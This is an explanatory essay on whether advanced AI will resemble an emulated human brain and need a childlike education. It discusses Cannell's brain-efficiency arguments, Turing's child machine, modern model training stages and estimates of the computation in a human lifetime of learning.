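# Whether advanced AI will resemble an emulated human brain and need to be educated like one

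## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. One long-standing view holds that a practical AGI will have to work much as a human brain does. It would start out knowing almost nothing, learn from about as much experience as a child gets, go through something like schooling, and end up with a mind much like a person's. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2015 that any practical AGI would be roughly brain-like, "similar to baby emulations". His reasons were that the brain's learning method is general and that its design is close to the physical optimum.

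The view runs together three claims:

1. The resource claim: training a human-level AI will take roughly as much computation and data as a human upbringing.
2. The schooling claim: the training will look like education, with a teacher, lessons in some sensible order, practice and correction.
3. The likeness claim: the resulting mind will resemble a human one in how it thinks and what it wants.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of lifetimes' worth of text, and it reasons and jokes like a person because people wrote the text. The likeness claim would then be true and the resource claim false. Another program might use only as much computation as a child's brain, train by playing a board game against itself, and end up with nothing human about it. A teacher might also lead a learner very unlike a human through a well-ordered course.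 The resource claim can also be only partly true, since a system might match the brain on computation and still need far more data.

People also use the claims for different purposes. A forecaster trying to predict when AGI will arrive needs the resource claim. Cannell cared at least as much about the likeness claim, because if AGI resembles a human child, the methods people use to raise children safely might work for AGI too.

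### What an emulation is

A whole brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model copied from a particular person's brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes making one by scanning the brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a model that processes signals in the same way. He compared this to moving an old program to a new computer when he spoke to the science writer John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves similarly. Or the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one, and run the old software without understanding it. Emulating a brain would require cheap computers, sufficiently fine scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell handles signals.

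Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation more precisely. A simulation matches its target's outputs, and an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, because the diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

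By this definition, the language models of 2026 are not emulations, however human they sound. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares them to airplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds. This matters for the likeness claim because a machine can behave like a person but work differently inside.

Nobody is close to emulating a person. The largest brain map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it in September 2026. Hobbyists soon had "virtual flies" playing video games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that no one had uploaded a fly. A wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell, so modellers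 have to guess those values or fit them to other data.

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and a human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. But as Schons explains, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of its real number of connections. He still thinks emulating a human brain is likely within a few decades.

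### Scanned adults and "baby emulations"

An em made from an adult is already educated. An em of a tax lawyer knows tax law the first time it runs, and it also has the lawyer's desires. Ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, as Hanson put it to Horgan. The costs are for scanning the brain and running the model, with no upbringing to pay for, so a scanned adult supports neither the resource claim nor the schooling claim.

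A baby emulation, by contrast, has the brain's way of learning but no experience, so its makers must teach it everything they want it to know. Cannell describes such a machine in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. A universal learning machine is a mind that starts with a simple general learning method and a reward system, and learns nearly everything else. In his account, an infant one contains a small amount of code for learning and a very large store filled with random noise. It also has a rough initial layout, a small library of simple innate circuits, and enough built-in complexity in its reward system to get learning started.

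Cannell used emulations as an analogy and did not predict that anyone would scan a brain to make AGI. He expected AGI to arrive around the time people could build and train artificial neural networks with roughly the brain's computing power, measured in neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons). Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, separates three routes to AGI: AI built from the ground up, AI loosely based on the brain's principles, and emulation of a whole brain. Cannell's forecast fits the second route, so failures in brain scanning do little to weaken it.

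Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that such AI would come before brain emulations even if scanning went well. Anyone trying to emulate a brain would have to learn a great deal about its learning algorithms, and somebody would presumably use that knowledge to build a new mind from scratch before the first emulation was ready. Hanson's comparison with old software counts against this, since an emulator is useful because its builder need not understand the software it runs.

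### Turing's child machine

The idea of an AI that starts as an infant is as old as the field. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it at the end of the paper that introduced his "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He had estimated how long it would take to write the program by hand, and concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10 billion to a million billion binary digits. Turing leaned to the low end, and said he would be surprised if playing the game well took more than a billion, about half of what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need about fifty years to produce a billion digits, even if they discarded none of their work.

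Turing's solution was to program a child's mind and educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." The mechanism might be small enough for people to program by hand, and he assumed, as a first approximation, that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. This is an early form of both the resource claim and the schooling claim. He didn't expect anyone to get the child program right on the first try, so the experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, revise it and repeat. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and hoped it would be faster.

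He did not expect the machine's schooling to be identical to a child's. The machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, and other children would make fun of it. He thought Helen Keller's education had shown that teaching could succeed as long as teacher and pupil could communicate with each other by some means.

He also remarked that if a teacher can reach the pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that gets across cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. So the machine would also need "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could tell it things.

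Since Turing, writers on general AI have reported that many researchers, perhaps most, still expect a human-level system to need an education much like a child's, though this is an impression and not a survey result. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist interviewed for the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human*, holds a current version of this view. He thinks ideas from neuroscience and child development could fix many of AI's present faults, and his laboratory tries to build systems that keep learning as children do.

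### How developers train a model in 2026

Modern AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. A *parameter* is an adjustable number in the network, usually the strength of one connection, and people often compare it with a synapse. A formula that predicts the price of a house as "a times the floor area, plus b" has two parameters, a and b. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at each step. At four binary digits, or bits, per parameter, the whole model takes up about 6.4 trillion bits. That is thousands of times Turing's guess for the imitation game, but within the range he quoted for the whole brain.

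The parameters start as random numbers. During pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, the units that a language model reads. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel makes about 120,000 tokens. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly so that the model would give the actual next token a higher probability.

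*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses the aim of pretraining as maximizing the sum of log P(token | the tokens before it) over the whole body of text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, that token contributes −1.39 to the sum. At 0.5, it contributes −0.69. Pretraining consists entirely of this process, repeated trillions of times. DeepSeek's larger model went through 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words.

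The computation used in training is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, so working out 3.2 × 1.5 + 0.7 takes two. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP for each parameter in use, per training token. For DeepSeek's model, that is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). FLOP/s means FLOP per second, a measure of speed. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 300 years to train the model, and ten thousand such chips would take about eleven days if they never idled.

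Many developers now add a middle stage, in which the model continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text, heavy in mathematics, science and code. This stage usually uses 100 to 500 billion tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The open model described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and then trained on about 100 billion in this middle stage, a little over one per cent as many.

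After pretraining, a model can continue any text, but it has had little training in answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on instructions paired with good responses. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count toward the loss.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training adjusts it according to a score for the result. DeepSeek's method has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two out of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so. DeepSeek does this separately for mathematics, coding and other fields, which produces a set of specialist models. It then trains a single model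 to imitate the specialists. This model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities closer to theirs.

Turing's point about punishments fits this order of stages rather well. A model learns something from every token in a page of text, but it may get only a single score for a long attempt at a mathematics problem. Pretraining serves as Turing's unemotional channel, and the rewards come once the model knows enough to produce some right answers.

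After testing, the company releases the model, and its parameters normally stop changing. Kanan told the University of Rochester that a model's knowledge is in effect frozen from then on. The model can still make better use of that knowledge by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from this extra computation during use and from the later training stages, and less from model size alone.

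The last term is *sample efficiency*, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or experience. If one learner can tell two species of bird apart after 100 labelled photographs and another needs 10,000 to do as well, the first is 100 times as sample-efficient at that task. Language models look very poor by this measure. Kanan estimates that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to read the text used to train a large model.

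How many examples a person or a model needs to learn something depends a good deal on where the counting starts. An adult who learns a new bird from one photograph has already spent decades looking at things, and a pretrained model can often pick up a made-up word from one example in its instructions. A fair comparison has to count everything the person has experienced since birth and everything the model has been trained on since its parameters were random. Even then, the newborn has a head start of unknown size from whatever evolution built into its brain.

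## The argument that practical AI must work like a brain

Cannell's case for "baby emulations" rests on the premises that the brain learns by a simple, general method and that its hardware is close to the physical optimum for its size and power. If both are true, he argues, engineers who want an affordable general AI will end up with much the same design as the brain's, because nothing very different would work as well. He also argues that experience determines what a general learner becomes, so a machine with the brain's design and human-like experience would develop something like a human mind.

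Cannell set out the hardware claim at length in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). He wrote that if brains are efficient enough, they are "what economically efficient intelligence looks like in practice". He inferred both the resource claim and the schooling claim from this.

### Two questions about the brain

In 2015 Cannell sorted the main views of future AI by whether the brain's algorithms for intelligence are simple or complex, and whether the brain runs them efficiently or wastefully. He placed three people, including himself, on the resulting map.

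| | The brain is wasteful | The brain is efficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Its algorithms are complex** | Yudkowsky: AI will have little in common with human minds | Hanson: brain emulations will come first |
| **Its algorithms are simple** | Nobody named | Cannell: AI will resemble the brain |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fits the position the map gives him fairly well. In *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), part of a long public argument with Hanson, he called the brain "a haphazard thing, thrown together by idiot evolution". He wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and give off around a million times the minimum heat. Given how people fumble simple problems, he saw no reason to think the brain's software was any nearer its limits. So he expected AI designers to move beyond "the tiny human dot in mind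 design space". The map leaves out the point that a messy brain doesn't require a messy AI. In the same essay, Yudkowsky was still asking how much of the AI problem a few large insights would solve.

Hanson fits less neatly into Cannell's boxes. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* he describes the brain's code as "a big tangled package" that nobody can easily break into useful pieces. He also thinks it is very well organised, because brain tissue is heavy and burns a lot of energy, so evolution had to keep finding more compact ways to fit new abilities into the old tissue. A programmer who needs a new function can instead open a blank file, because computer memory is plentiful. Hanson's view matches the "complex but efficient" box in these respects. However, Cannell says people in this box believe most of the mind's algorithms are innate, and Hanson describes the code in people's heads as the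 product of lifetime learning inside an evolved system.

Hanson expects emulations to come first mostly because of cost. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he argues that making artificial software as good as brain software at the things brains do best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. He thought it very unlikely that one team would find a key insight and build AGI quickly. In *What Would Happen If We Upload Our Brains to Computers?*, he told an audience that ordinary software might need centuries to match the brain at past rates of progress, so copying the brain's software looked like a shortcut.

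This forecast has fared badly so far. By 2026 trained models were doing a wide range of mental work, while brain mapping had only reached the fruit fly. Hanson compared brains with programs that people write by hand. He mentioned only in passing that statistical analysis of large datasets produces a few parts of artificial code, and whole systems are now produced that way. A trained neural network is also a big tangled package, but people can make one without scanning a brain.

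The box with no name in it covers the possibility that the brain's learning method is simple but its hardware is wasteful, or at least easy to outperform with more resources. If so, engineers could apply the general idea of learning from experience on quite different machines and would have no reason to copy anything else about the brain.

### Inherited programs and learned programs

At each moment, Cannell's universal learning machine takes in an observation, uses some computation to revise its internal program, and acts. He expects the machine to start with very little information compared with what it learns.

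The opposing view, evolved modularity, is associated with the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They picture the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each for a task such as recognising faces, choosing mates or avoiding predators. On this view, learning mostly fills in details within these programs.

Both sides expect an adult brain to have specialised regions, but they disagree about where the specialisation came from. One argument starts from the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold about 6 billion bits at two bits per letter. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10^15 bits, over 100,000 times as many, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. A genome could do so for a worm with a few hundred neurons. For a large brain, he says, it can only specify modules that grow by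 repeating a pattern. The main visual area in humans has 200 million neurons, and in his view it needs no more genetic instructions than any other module.

Cannell concludes from this sort of counting that 99.999 per cent of the information in an adult mind is cultural. That percentage can mislead, because the genome's six billion bits leave room for many specialised mechanisms, and a small reward system can determine what a huge memory contains.

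Experiments that change a brain area's input are better evidence. The best known was done on ferrets. According to Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Sharma and colleagues (2000) rerouted the nerves from the ferrets' eyes into the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The area developed detectors for edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as with normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests crude surgery might explain the poorer vision.

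He adds two findings in humans. Vuillerme and colleagues (2009) showed that people can learn to use sensory signals delivered to the tongue, and the research led to a device that gives blind people a primitive kind of sight. Some blind people also learn to find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes. Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned people who do this and found that much of the processing took place in what would normally be visual cortex. Echolocation impressed Cannell the most because it requires precisely timed coordination between movement and hearing, and no human ancestor had evolved to do it.

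Critics on LessWrong replied that none of these substitutes works as well as the original, and that people never echolocate like bats. They suggested that perhaps the brain was passing the signals to areas already specialised for the job. Cannell answered that the researchers had recorded from the rewired areas themselves, using electrodes in the ferrets and scanners in the people. That answers the objection about passing signals along, but it doesn't rule out the critics' other suggestion, that the cortex comes with a few built-in programs and the input selects one. Sight and hearing are both old senses, and an animal might inherit a common method for handling them. The ferret results do show that auditory cortex isn't limited to hearing, which counts against the strict form of evolved modularity, but they don't show that there is no limit to what the cortex can learn.

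### Calves, parrots and standard layouts

A newborn calf can walk within minutes, so it can't have learned to. Cannell replied that a small set of innate circuits, mostly in the brainstem at the base of the brain, can produce walking. Animals with small brains and short lives rely more on such circuits because they have less time to learn. He cited experiments in which researchers removed the cortex and found that rabbits rely on it relatively little for movement, large primates rely on it almost completely, and cats and dogs fall in between. He had already granted that some behaviour is innate, so the calf is evidence against only the purest version of his view, in which all behaviour is learned.

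Critics also asked why every human brain has the same areas in the same places. Cannell answered that an area near the incoming nerves from the eyes will get visual data and become visual, and that shorter wiring saves energy, so similar brains settle into similar layouts. He also mentioned people with severe hydrocephalus, who can still have above-average intelligence even though fluid has squeezed their brain tissue into a thin layer against the skull. This argument is weaker, because squeezed tissue may keep most of its original connections. Cannell's explanation from location is reasonable, but a genetic plan for each area would produce the same standard layout, so the layout is weak evidence for either explanation.

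In another exchange, a critic argued that parrots must have evolved special equipment for language, because they do better than cats at every language task anyone has tried despite having much smaller brains. Cannell offered to bet that parrots had more neurons than cats in the region corresponding to the cortex. He then cited a conference abstract reporting that neurons in the forebrains of parrots and songbirds are two to eight times as dense as in primate cortex. By that count, the largest birds have at least as many of these neurons as many species of monkey. The smallest monkeys have about 400 million cortical neurons, and a cat has about 300 million.

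He seems to have been right about the count, but neuron counts don't explain enough. Chimpanzees have about 6 billion cortical neurons, and the critic thought parrots beat them at language too. Cannell attributed this to the parrots' long period of learning and to how few chimpanzees anyone had tested. His own later figures are harder to explain. He gives humans about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, and long-finned pilot whales about 37 billion. If the learning method is the same everywhere and size determines the result, pilot whales should be very intelligent. They are probably held back by having no hands and no human culture, but that would mean a mind's development depends on much more than its learning machinery.

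Research on songbirds suggests part of what is missing. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, dopamine neurons in its brain respond differently depending on whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. The bird has an inborn drive to copy. If parrots have something similar and cats don't, parrots would do better than cats at speech tasks even with the same number of neurons and the same learning method.

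The last objection was that AI engineers in 2015 used different network designs for pictures and sound, and tuned each one carefully. One critic predicted that progress would come from more specialised designs, with separate ones for vision and language. Cannell had answered that these design choices contain very little information compared with what a network learns. He was closer to the truth, because by 2026 developers used one general type of network, the transformer, for text, images, sound and computer code.

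### Byrnes's compromise

Steven Byrnes thinks each side is right about a different part of the brain. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AI safety* (2022), he treats the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus and cerebellum as large learning systems, much as Cannell does. For the hypothalamus and brainstem, he recommends starting from evolved modularity, and expects to find many small components that the genome specifies for particular jobs. The first group, which he calls the learning subsystem, builds a model of the world and makes plans. The second, the steering subsystem, supplies reflexes and rewards, and so determines what the learning subsystem learns to do.

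The steering part has crude senses of its own. A region of the brainstem called the superior colliculus may contain an inborn face detector, which Byrnes says actually detects three dark blobs in a rough triangle. In mice, a similar circuit reacts to a dark blob growing in the upper part of the view, which is often a descending bird. A genome of about 25,000 genes could encode detectors this simple, but probably not a proper detector for trees or rivers.

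The theory must also explain how such a primitive system, which has no concept of a scientist, could make someone ashamed of a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning part learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. For example, when a baby gets a mild fright in a safe setting and laughs, a circuit strengthens its links to the patterns of thought that best predict the laughter. Years later, a purely verbal joke can set off the same reaction. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors. Cannell has proposed a similar mechanism, in which a crude innate detector finds the learned circuit that tends to be active at the same time.

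Some evidence supports the division. According to the essay in Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is roughly what Byrnes would expect, since a general learner can use repeated parts, while a collection of special-purpose instincts would need variety. The evidence is indirect, though, because we can't tell what cells compute from how many types there are. Most details of the theory are still untested.

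Byrnes and Cannell roughly agree on the size of the innate part. Byrnes guessed that a full description of human rewards would take thousands of lines of simplified code, and Cannell thought that sounded reasonable. They disagree more about its contents. Cannell thinks that curiosity and a general drive to keep one's options open explain most of what people want, apart from sex. He thinks children learn to seek status because they find out how much depends on what their parents believe. Byrnes is confident that the desire for status is partly innate. They also argued about why people hang landscapes on their walls and did not reach agreement.

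If Byrnes is even roughly right, Cannell overstates the importance of data when he says that "in the end it is all that matters". Squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans don't, although their learning machinery is similar. Experience explains some of the difference, but inborn rewards lead each animal to seek different experiences. An engineer could copy the human cortex perfectly, attach a different reward system, and get a mind that wants nothing a person wants. Whether upbringing could correct this is a separate question.

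### How close the brain is to the physical limit

Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree most directly about energy. Cannell estimates that the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each passing a signal about once every two seconds, or about 10^14 synaptic events a second. He assumes the brain uses 10 watts, though common estimates are nearer 20. At 10 watts, each event uses about 10^-13 joules.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A synaptic event therefore uses more than 30 million times the minimum, so Yudkowsky's "around a million" if anything understates the brain's inefficiency.

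Cannell replies that this is the minimum for a much easier task. A bit at the Landauer minimum either comes out wrong half the time or takes forever to switch. A fast, reliable bit needs closer to 10^-19 joules. A synapse also does more than switch a bit, because it in effect multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength. He assumes the more precise synapses do this to about 8 bits. Because charged particles move about at random, that much precision takes about 100,000 of them, at roughly 1.6 × 10^-20 joules each. One multiplication therefore uses 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, and 10^14 of them a second would use about 0.16 watts.

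The wiring uses more energy. Most of the brain's volume is fibres that carry signals from place to place, and most of the metal in a computer chip does the same job. Cannell models a wire as a row of segments, each a nanometre long, that use about 10^-19 joules apiece to pass on one bit. His figures imply about 10^18 nanometres of fibre, or a million kilometres, with each segment passing on about 10 bits a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 watt.

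So an ideal machine with the brain's layout might need a watt or two, while the real brain uses 10 or 20. On this estimate, evolution came within a factor of about ten of the limit, which is a very good result.

Cannell uses the same reasoning to explain why brains are slow. Each signal uses energy, so a brain that worked a million times faster would use a million times the power, which means 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts inside a skull. This contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without extra cooling.

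*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects Cannell's entire analysis of energy. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption of 8 bits. Cannell cites measurements that put average precision in one brain region at about 5 bits, which by the same model would take only about a thousand particles. He answers that the most precise synapses dominate the total. His limit also applies only to machines that use ordinary electrical wires and discard information as they compute. He considers superconducting and reversible computers too far off to matter.

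This argument is also in tension with one he made in 2015. He argued then that the brain must use its operations extraordinarily well, because it manages with 10^14 events a second while a graphics chip switches perhaps 10^18 times. That comparison counts a synaptic event as roughly one switch, but the energy estimate counts it as the work of 100,000 charge carriers. If the energy estimate's count is used, the brain's advantage in operations mostly disappears.

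### From an efficient brain to a brain-like AI

Even if Cannell is right about energy, the brain may not have the best possible way of learning. A chip can waste almost no power and still run a poor program. Cannell partly recognises this. *Brain Efficiency* covers energy, space, speed, circuits and data, but sets aside the efficiency of the mental software that people learn. He also concedes in a footnote that brains are probably very inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

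His best evidence on circuits comes from vision. People take between a tenth of a second and a second to recognise what is in a picture. Each step between brain areas takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps, and he doubts that any circuit could do it in many fewer. Since he thinks the cortex is general, he extends this conclusion from vision to everything else. But the evidence concerns only the finished circuit, which could be efficient even if it took a long time to find.

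Evolution could also select only from designs that living cells can build. Many image-recognition networks reuse one small set of parameters across the whole picture, so what they learn about an edge in one corner applies everywhere. Cannell notes that this is difficult or impossible for a brain, where each synapse has its own location. Machines can freely use this technique, which speeds up learning, and there may well be others like it.

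Cannell's argument seems to make matching the brain's hardware efficiency the first step towards AGI, but a commenter on *Brain Efficiency* thought the first step was to find algorithms as capable as the brain's. If so, a company with the right algorithms could use inefficient hardware and pay for the extra electricity.

Cannell's own forecast supports this. He estimated that someone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could run human-level agents on graphics chips at about a kilowatt each, a hundred times his estimate for the brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each agent would cost ten cents an hour. He still expected such agents to be enormously profitable. An employer who can run an agent for ten cents an hour has little reason to insist on a brain-like design that runs for a tenth of a cent, particularly if the less efficient design is available now.

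The power limit mostly applies to animals, whose brains have to run on the food they eat and lose heat through the skin. The largest data centres of 2026 draw hundreds of megawatts, and 500 megawatts would supply 25 million brains at 20 watts each. Even the overheated brain sped up a million times would need only 10 megawatts. It would not have to fit inside a skull, although spreading it out would lengthen the wires and increase the power it needs. A reader of Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) argued that a superintelligence could just build "a brain the size of a factory".

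Cannell had answered a similar objection in 2015. He said it was naive to use all the available power for one huge mind, because the parts of a computation have to wait for each other, and past some size it is better to run several minds side by side. This is a fair point about how large one mind should be, but it doesn't show that each mind has to work like a brain.

Whether Cannell's prediction came true depends on what "brain-like" means. He counts deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as a successful case of reverse-engineering the brain. If any large network of simple units that learns from data is brain-like, then it did come true, and at a time when many people doubted it. But such a loose definition is no help in predicting how much data a system will need or whether it will need a teacher. The prediction looks worse under a stricter definition. The essay in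 Asterisk points out that the transformer owes little to the brain, and Cannell agrees that backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter, is not biologically plausible in that form.

Cannell's claim about data has a similar problem. He says that a general learner growing up in a human body in the real world should develop something like a human mind, and that the same learner in a dolphin's body would learn to use sonar. He expected AGI to learn from the same general data as people do. But developers in 2026 mostly train their models on text written by people, and then on problems that a computer can mark. By his own reasoning, a different education should produce a different mind, even in a machine that learned exactly as a brain does.

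## How much computation it takes to train one human brain

A forecaster who takes the brain as a guide needs to know how much computation it performs while it grows up. One multiplication gives the answer:

lifetime compute = operations per second × seconds of learning

Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, which forecasters round to 10^9. Byrnes thinks 30 years is too long, because the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults, but counting 15 years would only halve the estimate. Leaving out sleep would reduce it by about another third. The number of operations per second is much harder to settle, and three defensible values for it give estimates a hundred times apart.

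### Three estimates

The lowest estimate takes its figure of 10^14 synaptic events per second from Cannell's energy argument. Counting each event as one FLOP gives 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime.

The middle estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. His best guess is about 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. The essay *Biological Anchors*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the reasoning as 10^15 synapses, each with about one spike a second, and about one FLOP per spike. This calculation uses five times as many synapses as Cannell's 2 × 10^14 and twice the spike rate, which accounts for the whole gap between 10^23 and 10^24.

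Cannell preferred a higher number when he compared brains with AI systems. A synapse can pass about 100 signals a second at most, but it averages about one. The brain's operations are *sparse*, meaning that it does very little work at a silent synapse. Graphics chips mostly do *dense* arithmetic, multiplying by every stored number at every step, even when the incoming signal is zero. To follow a synapse that might fire at any of 100 moments in a second, a chip would do 100 multiplications, about 99 of them by zero. Cannell therefore treated the brain's 10^14 sparse operations a second as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 dense ones, which gives a lifetime total of 10^25.

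| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Over 10^9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events at the average firing rate | 10^14 | 10^23 |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Cannell's equivalent in dense arithmetic | 10^16 | 10^25 |

The dense figure applies to reproducing a brain's activity moment by moment on graphics chips. It is too high if developers can skip the silent connections, which they can already partly do. DeepSeek, for example, uses only a small part of its larger model at each step.

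### How wide the uncertainty is

Carlsmith finds it plausible that doing what the brain does takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so lifetime compute could be between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required, which would mean more than 10^30 FLOP over a lifetime.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. He puts most trust in adding up the operations it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to perform its tasks. His report gives the brain 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 events a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 2 × 10^15. At the high figure, each event would have to require about 50 FLOP for the total to reach 10^17 FLOP a second. That could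 be right if neurons do more than multiply and add, and some research suggests that computation also takes place in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals.

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computation those systems use to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain. His estimates from the visual cortex are weak evidence that the main range isn't much too low. Estimates from some newer models of retinal neurons are higher, but he trusts those even less.

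The energy method gives an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer minimum, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP requires at least a few erasures, the brain can't be doing much more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, though several of the experts he consulted were confident in such arguments. He also mentions a fourth method, based on the amount of communication between neurons, mostly in the hope that someone else will work on it.

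These estimates are for how much computation is enough, given the right software. The minimum could be much lower, because the best way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may favor low estimates. Besides FLOP, a computer needs other resources, such as memory. Storing all the synaptic strengths in Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

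Carlsmith's report estimates only the brain's computation per second. Multiplying that rate by the length of a lifetime assumes that the brain's ordinary operation already includes the computation it needs to learn. Artificial networks need separate computation for training. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. A computer that can run a human-level AI may therefore be nowhere near powerful enough to train one, which is why forecasters moved from comparing computers with brains to comparing training runs with lifetimes.

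### Cannell's P = C × T

In 2022 Cannell proposed that the same calculation explains much more than the human case. In his model, a learning system's capability follows P = C × T, where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps it learns for. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses, so C is 10^9. It takes 10^6 seconds (roughly ten days) to mature, at 100 steps a second, so T is 10^8 and P is 10^17.

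He claimed that the capabilities of the best brains and the best artificial networks are proportional to P, provided that the system's design and learning method are flexible and efficient enough and its memory roughly matches the amount of data it learns from. Some of his results are below.

| System | Synapses | Learning time | P (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^4 | About a day | 10^11 |
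| Honey bee | 10^9 | About 10 days | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^10 | About 4 months | 10^19 |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10^12 | About 8 months | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^12 | About 3 years | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a program that plays Minecraft | | | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | | | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 2 × 10^14 | About 30 years | 10^25 |

This fit is a weaker test than it first appears, even though it spans 14 orders of magnitude, from worms to people.

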